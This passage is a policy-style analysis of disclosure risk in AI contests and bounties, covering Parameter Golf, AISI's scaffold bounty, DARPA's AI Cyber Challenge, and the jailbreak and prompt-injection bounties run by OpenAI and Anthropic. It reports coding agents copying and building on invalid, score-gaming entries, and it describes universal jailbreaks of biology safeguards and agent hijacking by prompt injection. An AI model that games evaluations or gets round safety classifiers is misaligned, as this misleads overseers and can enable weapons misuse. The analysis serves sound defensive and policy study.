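These rules applied only to entrants. Another clause required them to put their code in a public repository under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. Someone on the Entity List could not enter the contest but could read every entry on the day it appeared.

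The terms do not provide for reviewing entries for possible misuse. The closest provision bans content that contains or describes harmful or illegal activity. This would cover an entry with a threatening description, but probably not a better way to compress a model.

Entrants kept the rights to their work. OpenAI received a non-exclusive licence to use it, and stated that it owed entrants no confidentiality and had the same position as any member of the public. The company therefore gained no lead over its rivals from the entries themselves. It also gave up any real chance to hold back a worrying result, because a pull request was public before OpenAI's staff looked at it. Staff could remove an entry from the contest's repository, but not from the entrant's own repository or the computers of anyone who had already copied it.

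### What six weeks of entries achieved

More than 1,000 people took part and sent in over 2,000 submissions. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, a study from the University of Wyoming, analysed 2,037 pull requests and divided the contest into three periods:

| Period | Best verified score (BPB) | Some of the main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 18–23 March | 1.224 to 1.12 | More context during scoring, fewer bits per weight |
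| 23 March–22 April | 1.12 to 1.064 | Larger vocabulary, repeated use of the same layers |
| 23–30 April | 1.064 to 1.058 | Further training on text already scored, correction of rounding errors |

The first five days produced more improvement than the next five weeks. Much of the early gain came from correcting a baseline that OpenAI had deliberately kept simple. The baseline cut the test text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and scored each block separately, so the model had almost no context for the first words of each block. Contestants used overlapping blocks, which gave nearly every token 960 tokens of context. This lowered the score by 0.032 without changing the model, but scoring took 16 times as much computation.

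Contestants also stored each weight in six bits instead of eight. That freed about four megabytes, which they used for wider layers and two extra layers. Later entries ran some layers several times in a row, which deepened the computation without making the file bigger. The final entries also used *test-time training*, in which the model predicts a stretch of text, is scored on it, and then trains on it before moving to the next.

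An entry that Paudel and Sheshappanavar date to 1 May set a record of 1.0565. This is also the best score in CodeSOTA's *Parameter Golf*, a copy of the official leaderboard. The typical probability assigned to the correct byte had risen from 43% to 48%.

To find out which techniques had helped, Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the average score of entries that used a technique with the average of those that did not. This comparison favors techniques invented late, because people added them to entries that were already good, so they repeated it among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10. Most of the apparent gains nearly disappeared. The largest exception was n-gram backoff, a decades-old method that counts which symbols tend to follow the last few and mixes those counts into the model's predictions. Entries that used it were better by 0.080 on average.

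That exception is doubtful. Both groups contain only scores below 1.10, so a lead of 0.080 means the average n-gram entry scored below 1.02, which is better than any score OpenAI verified. OpenAI had verified only 61 of the 1,810 submissions in the dataset, and entrants reported most of the other scores themselves. The study excluded scores below 0.9 as probable errors, but invalid entries could also score above 0.9.

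*Parameter Golf*, a history of the contest by the blogger leon2k2k2k, explains how some methods went wrong. One n-gram method checked the token it was about to predict before deciding whether to offer a prediction. A related method, PPM-D, used probabilities that added up to more than one, and it gave no gain once they were computed correctly. The winning entry included a corrected n-gram method, which contributed little. The real progress came from many small changes, few of them worth more than 1%.

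### How entrants and their agents copied one another

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, published in May 2026, reports that the vast majority of submitters mentioned using AI coding agents. The contest's terms excluded entries "generated by a macro, bot, or other automated means", but OpenAI evidently did not apply this rule to code that a person wrote with an agent. The company welcomed the agents because they let people with less experience set up experiments and test speculative ideas easily.

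Agents also made copying nearly effortless. Many submissions were small changes to a leading entry, which was often useful because good ideas spread quickly and other people refined them. But when an entry broke the rules and got a very good score, agents sometimes copied it and kept building on its invalid approach.

In one example from a GitHub discussion (2026), some entries went through the test text twice and reported scores close to 0.1, when the best legitimate score was still above 1. An organiser objected that on the second pass the model was predicting text it had already been shown. One entrant saved notes from a Claude Code session that listed these scores and put n-gram methods ahead of improvements to the model itself, although the notes marked one of the two entries as disputed.

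OpenAI started the contest without a complete set of rules, and entrants and organisers worked out four basic conditions as it ran. For example, a prediction could depend only on earlier text, and each token could be scored only once. Rule changes hurt entrants who had built on ideas that were no longer allowed. One entrant, Maio, had just written about his first score below 1.0 in *Return to the Competition* when the organisers banned n-gram caching on 27 March, which put his entry at risk the same day.

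A less visible error lasted until the end of the contest. According to leon2k2k2k, contestants had been copying a data preparation script that withheld only the first 10,000 documents from training. The test used the first 50,000, so models had trained on 80% of it. On the last day, contestants submitted several entries with claimed scores as low as 1.043. The organisers disqualified them, although most of the contestants responsible had copied the script without knowing about the error.

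The same thing can happen in much smaller contests. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) describes a competition for models that solve linguistics puzzles, where submissions were also public throughout. The first- and fifth-place entries ran the same script with different spacing, and the gap between their scores was due to chance alone.

At times Parameter Golf received hundreds of submissions a day, more than OpenAI's staff could read. Sponsors of bug bounties have had a similar problem with AI-written reports. OpenAI built a triage bot on Codex, its coding agent, to check new entries and flag some for human review. It also reran every entry on the main leaderboard before accepting its score. Both checks tested whether a score was genuine. The entries were already public by then, so checking them for dangerous content at that stage would have been too late to stop anyone from reading them.

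### How much carries over to large models

The finished models are harmless. When leon2k2k2k asked the baseline and a near-record model to multiply 15 by 13, neither gave the answer, and both often drifted into nonsense. Any risk from the contest comes from methods that other developers could apply to much larger models.

Most of the contest's gains are poor candidates for this. Overlapping blocks changed how the organisers measured a model without making the model better. The larger vocabulary had 8,192 entries, far fewer than the about 50,000 GPT-2 had in 2019. Running the same layers several times makes sense when storage is tight, but a developer with plenty of storage can add layers instead. Paudel and Sheshappanavar warn that the best combinations would change if the contest's limits were looser.

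Compression is more useful outside the contest. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes at eight bits per weight and 75 at six, so storing fewer bits lets people run an open-weight model on cheaper hardware. But contestants mostly took their compression methods from published research, which a misuser could already have used to shrink an open model. GPTQ, which rounds a layer's weights in a way that keeps its output nearly unchanged, dates from 2023, and a method for correcting the remaining error dates from 2024.

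The waiting-time formula can't quantify the contest's effect because it requires the factor by which a method cuts the compute needed for a given performance. Parameter Golf held compute constant and also limited the file size. The 14% fall in the score combines improvements in training, compression and the techniques used at test time.

Small scale makes dangerous spillovers less likely but does not rule them out. Muon also began as a trick for a very small model, and by 2026 OpenAI was using it in the contest's baseline. Some of Parameter Golf's new ideas, such as XSA, a modified form of attention, may prove useful in larger models. A reviewer judging them in April 2026 would have had no more evidence than a reviewer of Muon had in October 2024.

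The contest's small scale reduced the risk of misuse, but OpenAI seems to have chosen it for other reasons. In its account of the results, OpenAI said it wanted a problem that was interesting, simple to state and easy to verify, and that it hoped to discover talent. It did not discuss possible misuse of the methods in that account or in the contest's terms. The same terms would offer no protection in a contest with larger models.

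### The UK bounty for evaluations and scaffolds

The British bounty asked for work that was closer to misuse. AISI, then still named the AI Safety Institute, launched the programme in November 2024 to seek agent scaffolds and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A scaffold is software that surrounds a model with tools, instructions and error handling so that the model can act over many steps. The evaluations test whether a model can carry out harmful actions on its own, such as copying itself across the internet.

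A better scaffold makes a model more capable without further training. A fraud ring that could never afford to train a model could put a published scaffold around an existing one within hours. AISI wanted strong scaffolds because testing a model with a weak one can make it look safer than it is. But a strong scaffold also makes the model more capable for anyone else who uses it.

AISI ran the programme in two stages. Applicants first sent in a design for an evaluation or a proposal for a scaffold, and a member of the technical staff reviewed each one. People whose evaluation designs passed received £2,000 for computing costs and agreed a schedule with AISI, which gave them feedback as they built. The full payment depended on the finished work meeting AISI's criteria. AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, and more for exceptional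 work. It offered to buy or license the scaffolds.

This costs much more per result than an open contest. Parameter Golf's credits were about $500 per submission, and the contestants were unpaid. In return, AISI could specify what it needed and reject a bad or dangerous idea before anyone spent weeks on it. However, a rejected applicant still had the idea. In its announcement, AISI described a review of proposals, not people, and mentioned no background checks.

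AISI published its standard for evaluations and template code for bounty applicants, who built scaffolds for Inspect, its public testing software. Eight days after launching the bounty, AISI released dozens of evaluations as Inspect Evals. In June 2026, it also released parts of the software behind its own tests.

It has kept other material private. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* reports that an earlier round of tests in chemistry and biology used over 600 private questions written by experts. Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training their models on them and readers from using them as a guide to which knowledge matters for a weapon.

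In its announcement, AISI promised neither to publish the commissioned work nor to withhold it. The bounty differed more clearly from Parameter Golf in that AISI received the work before the public did and could decide separately whether to release each piece. It might release a general test of coding skill but keep a test of self-copying private. Depending on the contract, a developer who had sold AISI only a licence to a scaffold might still be free to publish it.

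### What entrants lose when they cannot see each other's work

Applicants for AISI's bounty mostly worked alone, although AISI offered to match people with similar ideas. In Parameter Golf, everyone could start from the best entry so far. An experiment from computational biology gives some idea of how much this difference matters.

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran the same programming contest under different rules on TopCoder, a platform for competitive programmers. The problem, from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that worked out which gene segments made up each of 100,000 genetic sequences. The score combined accuracy with speed. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the 733 people who signed up by skill, then split each successive three at random among three groups, so that the groups were nearly equal in ability.

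In the closed group, entrants could see each other's scores but not each other's code during the two-week contest. In the open group, entrants could read each program as soon as its author submitted it. A third group worked under closed rules for the first week and open rules for the second. Each group had $2,000 in prizes. In the closed group, all of it went to the top five entrants each week. In the open group, half went to the top five and half to the people whose earlier code the top five said they had used.

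| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Times people opened others' code | 0 | 654 | 1,359 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

People made less effort when others could use their work. Fewer people took part in the open group, and those who did submitted an average of three programs each, compared with seven in the closed group. In a survey that 60% of participants answered, the open group reported 10.0 hours of work and the closed group 14.1.

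The open group nevertheless produced the best program by a wide margin. Thirty of its 33 active members read other people's code, opened 34 programs each on average, and saw their scores rise together as they adopted the leaders' methods. The benefit went mainly to the top entrants. The best tenth in the open group scored at least 94, compared with 47 in the closed group, but the open group's median score was slightly lower.

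Reuse also narrowed the search. Experts hired by the researchers sorted the submissions by the combination of techniques each one used, and found 19 combinations in the open group and 27 in the closed one. This was partly because the open group made fewer submissions. But its individual entrants also tried fewer approaches, and the group concentrated on a few that had already done well.

An important weakness of the experiment is that it tried each set of rules only once. A single brilliant early program could have lifted everyone in the open group. The third group's results mostly fall between those of the other two, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't rule it out. First place also paid half as much in the open group, which could have discouraged people even if nobody had read their code. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that open contests generally give better solutions.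 They are more confident that there is a trade-off between effort and variety on one side and reuse on the other.

Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, concludes from the experiment that sharing during a contest works best when people already know an effective approach and want to improve it. If nobody has a good approach yet and the sponsor wants many different attempts, sharing only at the end may work better.

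By this rule, both sponsors chose sensibly. Parameter Golf had a working baseline and a single score to improve. AISI wanted a broader set of tests, and someone writing a test of self-copying has little need to see other people's tests of different skills. AISI therefore lost less by closing its contest than OpenAI would have. The scaffolds are an exception because, like training code, they improve through repeated small changes.

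### Sharing among entrants without sharing with everyone

In the experiment, "open" meant open to about 244 registered people. A sponsor can therefore let entrants build on each other's work without publishing it to the world. But 46 people in the open group looked at others' programs, about seven each, and never submitted one. They outnumbered the contributors. Someone who signed up intending to misuse the work could do the same without attracting attention.

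Private sharing would have been difficult for Parameter Golf. OpenAI would have had to check the identities of over 1,000 people and trust all of them not to pass the code on. It would also have lost the casual readers who became entrants, and young researchers would have had no public work to show to other employers. That would have been a lot to give up to protect methods that were mostly in the literature already. Private sharing would make more sense for a contest in agent scaffolds with a few dozen vetted teams.

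Other sponsors insist on publication. ARC Prize, a competition for AI systems that solve abstract visual puzzles, requires winners to release their solutions as open source before they collect the prize money. This spreads good methods that a company might otherwise keep to itself. But a winner who has doubts about releasing a method must give up the prize to keep it private, and the most capable methods earn the largest prizes. Parameter Golf made publication a condition of entry, so the losing methods became public too. DARPA, the US military's research agency, also required winners to publish in its contest for systems that find and repair software flaws, whose results were more directly useful to defenders.

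## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: a prize that required publication

The AI Cyber Challenge was a contest to build AI systems that find security flaws in software and repair them without human help. DARPA ran it from August 2023 to August 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's agency for advanced health research. It focused on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, because hospitals, power companies and telephone networks depend on it. Entrants kept their work private while the contest ran. At the end, the finalists had to publish their systems, although attackers could also use them to find flaws.

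### The prizes and the duty to publish

DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024). Up to seven small businesses could win $1 million each with a written proposal. The top seven teams in the semifinal would receive $2 million each, and the top three in the final would receive $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The health agency ARPA-H committed $20 million to the prizes and to getting the technology into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

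Every team needed at least one US citizen or permanent resident. Other members could have any nationality, as long as they were not on the US Treasury's sanctions list. The rules banned teams from sharing technical approaches with each other. Boudreau and Lakhani's programming experiment suggests that such a ban reduces quality somewhat but produces more variety, and the seven finalists did build quite different systems.

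A team that reached the final had to release its semifinal and final systems within two weeks of the contest's end, under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. It had to agree to this before it could compete in the final or accept a semifinal or final prize. The rules exempted anything a team owned before the contest's kickoff in March 2024 and any outside commercial products its system relied on. The $1 million small-business prizes did not require publication.

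Finalists also had to give DARPA their source code, and DARPA could publish it if a team failed to. The agency could therefore examine each system before the public saw it, which OpenAI could not do with entries to Parameter Golf. But the rules included no procedure for a system that turned out to be too dangerous to release.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

DARPA calls these entries *cyber reasoning systems*. Each system searches a program's source code for possible flaws and tries to confirm each one by constructing an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. If it succeeds, it writes a patch, rebuilds the program, and checks that the input no longer causes the problem and that the program still passes its usual tests. If the patch fails, the system uses the error messages to revise it.

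*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of all seven finalists. The researchers included members of the winning team and of Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped run the contest. They found that every finalist used fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing is fast but gets stuck when random changes rarely produce a valid input, as with a compressed file or a PDF.

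A language model can get past this obstacle by reading the code that handles the format and writing a short script to build a suitable file. Most finalists combined the two methods. When the model's input failed to trigger a flaw, the fuzzer used it as a starting point. Some systems also gave the model a record of which parts of the program the fuzzer had reached.

### Points for repair

The scoring gave teams a strong reason to work on patches. According to a March 2025 announcement by DARPA (2025), a patch carried three times the weight of a discovery. Zhang and colleagues give the details. An input that proved a flaw was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. A correct judgement on whether someone else's bug report was valid earned up to 1. Each of these scores fell over time, from its full weight w to half of it at the deadline:

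score = w × (0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time))

Teams could also earn points by correctly linking findings about the same flaw. Linking a proof to its patch added half the combined score of the two, so a team that immediately found, patched and linked a flaw received 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points, compared with 2 for only finding it.

The organisers multiplied each challenge score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r was the share of submissions that were accurate. A team that was wrong half the time lost only 6% of its score, so teams had room to experiment. But a patch counted only if it withstood every input that any team or the organisers had found to trigger the flaw.

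The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proving flaws, 70.1 points. It earned only 14.2 points for patches because of a bug in the software that submitted them, and it finished sixth of seven teams.

The contest also gave no points for turning a crash into a working attack, so teams had less reason to develop that ability. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, systems had built attacks against their opponents. But a flaw that crashes a program is often the starting point for an attack, and anyone who has the teams' code can use it to find flaws without repairing them.

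Finding flaws is also easier to automate than fixing them. A program either crashes on an input or it doesn't, but a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried two AI coding agents on the contest's flaws and had people review the patches that passed the automatic checks. Reviewers rejected 38% of these patches from one agent and 46% from the other. Some patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others subtly changed what the program did.

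Among the finalists, Team Atlanta's patches were 84% accurate, and those from Trail of Bits, a security company, were 79% accurate. Two other teams scored only 32% and 23%, mostly because they made bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. Defenders therefore still need someone to check the patches. Attackers can skip that review, though they need skill to exploit a crash.

### What the final produced

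The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs, and the systems could also score by finding flaws already in the code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won by a wide margin.

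Published accounts of these results differ, partly because DARPA first said it had planted 70 flaws. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* therefore reported that teams had found 77% and patched 61%. With the corrected total of 63, the figures are 86% and 68%. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA's announcement describes it as a share of those "identified". Teams patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

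The count of real flaws also grew after the event. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives the number of flaws that independent engineers later reproduced. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that handled the reports.

| Account | Real flaws | Patched by the systems |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, August 2025 | 18 | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 25 | 12 |
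| Woeste | 27 | Not given |

None of the three explains the differences. DARPA published its count on the day it announced the winners, so later checks probably added crashes or separated some that DARPA had counted together.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task". *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the prize ceremony slides by DARPA's contest manager, Andrew Carney, defines this as the cost of each successful submission, rather than of each flaw found. A submission could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on a report or a set of linked findings. The slides give total spending of $359,000, close to the $355,000 total from Zhang and colleagues' figures. At $152 each, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 submissions, so many of them must have concerned the same flaws.

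The cost per distinct flaw was 20 times the published figure. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 on computing and AI models and correctly linked 34 proofs to working patches, or roughly $3,000 for each flaw found and repaired. This is still cheap compared with skilled labour, but it leaves out the two years of development.

The results may also understate what the systems could do. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori, which placed third, stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

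### Reporting the real flaws

The organisers used coordinated disclosure for the real flaws. In a simple case from the semifinal, Team Atlanta's system found a bug in SQLite, a database engine used in billions of devices. The team reported it through SQLite's usual process, and the developers fixed it, according to a post on the oss-sec mailing list.

After the final, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, asked OSTIF to help. OSTIF chose the security firm Ada Logics to reproduce each flaw before anyone contacted the software's volunteer maintainers. Maintainers already receive many poor reports, and the organisers did not want to add to them. In several cases, they included a system's patch with the report.

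All 27 flaws were reproducible, but Woeste explains that some were not security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading Microsoft Office files, tell users to expect any kind of error when it processes a document, so they do not count such errors as flaws. Some projects had already fixed their flaws. Zhang and colleagues' list of 25 includes two buffer overflows, a type of memory error that attackers often exploit. Most of the flaws in Java programs only made the program run out of memory.

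The systems became public before this work was finished. Four teams released theirs on 8 August 2025, the day DARPA announced the winners, and the others were due within weeks. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues were still leaving out details of the real flaws because maintainers had not fixed them all. Meanwhile, anyone could have run a released system on the same programs and perhaps found the same flaws.

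DARPA could have closed this gap by waiting until the maintainers had fixed the flaws or a disclosure deadline had passed, but its two-week rule left no time for that. The harm was probably small, since many of the flaws were minor, but DARPA could not have known this when it wrote the rule.

### Why DARPA wanted the systems public

DARPA's case starts with the people who maintain open-source software. Carney told AFCEA, an association for defence and technology professionals, that some highly critical projects have a single unpaid maintainer who works on them in their spare time. Such a person cannot afford an expensive security product. Nextgov's *DARPA prepares to assess top teams in DEF CON AI-cyber competition* (2025) reports that the agency also wanted to help the owners of critical infrastructure without adding to their costs.

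Carney also told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that hackers were already using AI for malicious tasks and to review code. If attackers already have such tools, withholding the contest's systems mainly deprives defenders. Zhang and colleagues add that the systems can repair flaws as well as find them, and conclude that the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse.

Attackers can use the same published system. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that these tools give attackers a potential advantage if they can get the same data. An attacker needs only one useful flaw, and a defender who finds it first still has to write a good patch and get everyone to install it. A US health official quoted by CyberScoop said health-care organisations can take an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days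 in most other industries.

A published patch can help an attacker, because it shows which code was wrong. The contest's systems were good at analyzing changes to code. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the planted flaws. It missed 22 that the finalists found, and 15 of those were in recent changes that the systems had been told to examine. Someone might adapt this ability to study a new patch and attack users who have not installed it, although the contest did not test that.

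### What the release gave attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe's test depends on how much of this attackers could have done anyway. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, so standard public tools could find more than half. But conditions were ideal, because Zhang and colleagues ran it only on the parts of each program that contained flaws. The finalists found flaws beyond those the fuzzer found largely by using language models that attackers could also rent.

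The engineering that made these parts work together was hard for attackers to get elsewhere. Many of the original releases depended on the contest's cloud setup, which made them hard to run. The release therefore probably gave the most help to attackers in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who can operate complicated software but would not have spent two years building it.

More people can run later versions of the systems. Trail of Bits, which placed second, released a version of Buttercup that runs on an ordinary laptop with a small AI budget (Trail of Bits, *Buttercup is now open-source!*, 2025). Georgia Tech reports that the winning system, Atlantis, can now run on everyday machines too. Volunteers needed both changes to use the systems, but the changes lower attackers' costs by the same amount.

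AI companies could still restrict use of the finalists' systems after the code was published, because those systems relied mainly on commercial models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The publication rule did not cover those models, and the companies can refuse access to them. A user who is refused can try substituting an open-weight model, but the contest provides little evidence of how well that works, because only one finalist used fine-tuned open models in the final. As open-weight models improve, the released code will become more useful to attackers even if no one changes it.

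### How people have used the systems since

DARPA and ARPA-H offered a further $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Woeste gives separate totals for three teams, which may overlap with the 83:

| Team | Flaws found | Progress on fixes |
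|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, 36 patched |
| Team Atlanta | 25 in 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22, of which 12 relate to the Linux kernel | Not given |

These benefits are substantial, but they do not show that publication was necessary. The finalists made all of these discoveries, and they would have had their own systems even if DARPA had kept every entry private. The accounts of the aftermath include no comparable figures for maintainers who downloaded and ran a system themselves.

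A clearer benefit of publication was that the teams could use each other's work. OpenSSF now hosts FuzzingBrain and OSS-CRS, a framework from Georgia Tech that can run several teams' systems together. In an OpenSSF post, Jeff Diecks reports that the framework's developers reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found 20% to 40% of them wrong, even though they had passed every automatic test. Choosing among patches from several systems worked as well as or better than using the best single system. Public code made this much easier, though the teams could have arranged it privately.

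Infrastructure operators have been slow to take up the technology. A Theori researcher told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators thought their own staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits, working with the US health department, has had more success with medical devices, but it had to build a new system for that work. Many operators will still benefit indirectly when maintainers fix software that their equipment contains.

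None of these accounts mentions an attack that used a released system, but this is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. Organisers and participants wrote most of the accounts, and none of them set out to look for misuse. A victim may discover which flaw an attacker used, but usually cannot tell whether a person, a fuzzer or one of these systems found it. Defenders, by contrast, have good reason to publicise the flaws they find, and DARPA paid some of them to find more.

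Attackers probably also gain less from this release now, because general-purpose models have improved. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because of its skill at finding flaws, the Theori researcher said his field had been living in that world "for a while now".

DARPA could have helped maintainers without releasing the systems to everyone, including attackers. Google's OSS-Fuzz service already runs fuzzers on open-source projects for free and sends the results to their maintainers. A similar service could have run the contest's systems and checked their patches, which would have spared volunteers the computing bill and much of the review. But someone would have had to fund the service for years, and companies would have had to trust it with their private code. Outside researchers would also have found it harder to improve the systems.

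## Bug bounties for AI products and their safeguards

After DARPA's final, the organisers reported the real flaws privately so that maintainers could fix them first. AI companies also ask people who find flaws in their products to report them privately, and pay for the reports. This works well for ordinary software bugs but less well for failures of a model's safeguards. Companies accept reports of the most dangerous failures mainly from people they have vetted and who have agreed to keep the findings secret.

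### A software bug from report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds that changing a number in a web address opens another ChatGPT user's saved conversation. Under the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, which the company Bugcrowd hosts, she must stop testing, report the bug promptly and delete any data she has seen. She may not make her report conditional on payment.

OpenAI's staff then *triage* the report, which means checking that the bug is real, new and serious enough to act on. They start with the rating from Bugcrowd's standard severity scale and can change it, but they must explain why if they lower it. More serious bugs earn larger rewards, and those in the lowest class earn nothing. OpenAI credits only the first person to report a bug that leads to a change.

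The researcher keeps the details confidential while engineers fix the bug. OpenAI's security team aims to let her publish within 90 days of her report, a common period in the software industry. Some finders treat the 90 days as a deadline and publish when it expires, whether or not the vendor has fixed anything. OpenAI's rules require the researcher to wait for permission, so she has less power to hurry a slow vendor. Finally, under its policy on CVE numbers (the identifiers in a public catalogue of software flaws), OpenAI publishes an advisory and names the finder if she wishes.

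She also needs legal protection, because in many countries entering a computer system without permission is a crime even with good intentions. OpenAI offers *safe harbour*, a promise to treat research as authorised if it follows the rules. The promise covers only OpenAI's own systems, so someone who tests how its agents use another company's tools must also obey that company's terms. In a policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists urged the US Congress to support both safe harbours and bounties for AI flaws. Congress had already provided for AI bug bounties at the Defense Department in its defence law for 2024.

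AI developers now submit reports of flaws as well as receive them. OpenAI's systems have found previously unknown flaws in other organisations' software, and the company has adopted a policy for disclosing them privately. It expects such disclosure to become necessary as models get better at finding flaws.

### OpenAI's three kinds of bounty

OpenAI runs separate programmes for software flaws, for misuse of its products and for failures of its biological safeguards:

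| | Security bounty | Safety bounty | Biology bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for | Flaws in software and infrastructure | Mainly hijacked agents, leaked company information and evasion of account controls | A universal jailbreak |
| Who can take part | The public | The public | Vetted applicants |
| Highest payment | $172,000 with bonuses | $7,500 | $50,000 |
| Findings rewarded | 409 by March 2026 | 6 by June 2026 | Not given |

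The count of 409 security flaws since April 2023 comes from Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI raised its top payment from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. In November 2026, the company added bonuses that can bring the total for an exceptional flaw to $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Other critical flaws in its main products earn up to $30,000 before bonuses.

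OpenAI's *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) set out the scope of the second programme in March. It focuses mainly on agents, meaning models that browse, send messages and use other software on someone's behalf. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads them follows them. OpenAI pays for reports of such attacks if they make a victim's agent leak sensitive information or do something harmful at least 50% of the time. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the highest payment is $7,500.

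This programme excludes *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI had already excluded them from the security bounty on the grounds that they are not separate bugs an engineer can fix directly and often take substantial research to address. OpenAI makes case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy.

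OpenAI does pay for biology jailbreaks, but only through private bounties. It opened the first in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent (OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025) and the second in September for GPT-5. Entrants had to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across many requests. In this case, a single prompt had to get the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers without triggering moderation. The first person to find one would receive $25,000, and the first team to answer all ten questions using several prompts would receive $10,000, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). The company invited people it already trusted, reviewed applications from others, and required everyone to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

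The April 2026 round again offered $25,000, for five questions put to GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's desktop coding program (OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*). In July, OpenAI made the bounty permanent and doubled the prize to $50,000. It did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won an earlier round.

### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic has published more about its results. Its bounties test *constitutional classifiers*, filters that it trains from a written list of rules to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

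| Round | Highest reward | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced August 2024, invited testers | $15,000 | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| February 2025, public challenge | Not given | 339 participants, over 300,000 chat interactions | $55,000 shared by four teams, one with a universal jailbreak |
| May 2025, invited testers | $25,000 | Not given | Not given |
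| Continuing programme | $35,000 | Not given | Not given |

In the first round, Anthropic gave testers ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all of them in detail. VentureBeat reported that nobody had succeeded after two months. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams passed all eight levels of the public challenge, one with a universal jailbreak, one with a borderline universal jailbreak, and two with several separate jailbreaks.

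The two rounds tested different versions of the filters, so the results don't show that the public found something the experts had missed. Chance could also explain the difference. Suppose the filters were equally strong both times, and each participant independently had a 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the rate in the public round. The probability that all 183 people in the first round would fail is then (1 − 1/339)^183, or about 58%. So a bounty that ends without a winner is only weak evidence that a safeguard is sound, even after 3,000 hours of work.

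Anthropic later reported that the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. This rate measures something different from the bounty, because a filter can stop 95% of attempts and still fail against someone who finds a technique that works every time.

Invited participants in the first and third rounds tested safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released to the public (Anthropic, 2024; Anthropic, 2025), so the company could fix weaknesses before customers could exploit them. The continuing programme covers released models. Its aims include testing whether Anthropic's monitoring detects attacks and giving people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks already circulating.

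### What secrecy protects and what it costs

A universal jailbreak for biology questions can stay dangerous longer than most software bugs, because a fix may miss some variations and the same technique may work on another company's model. If the finder published it after 90 days, some of the models it worked on might still be vulnerable.

Testing itself produces dangerous material, because testers prove that a jailbreak works by getting detailed answers to forbidden questions. Vetting entrants at least lets a company know who has those answers. Proposals for tiered access to biological data are based on the same idea.

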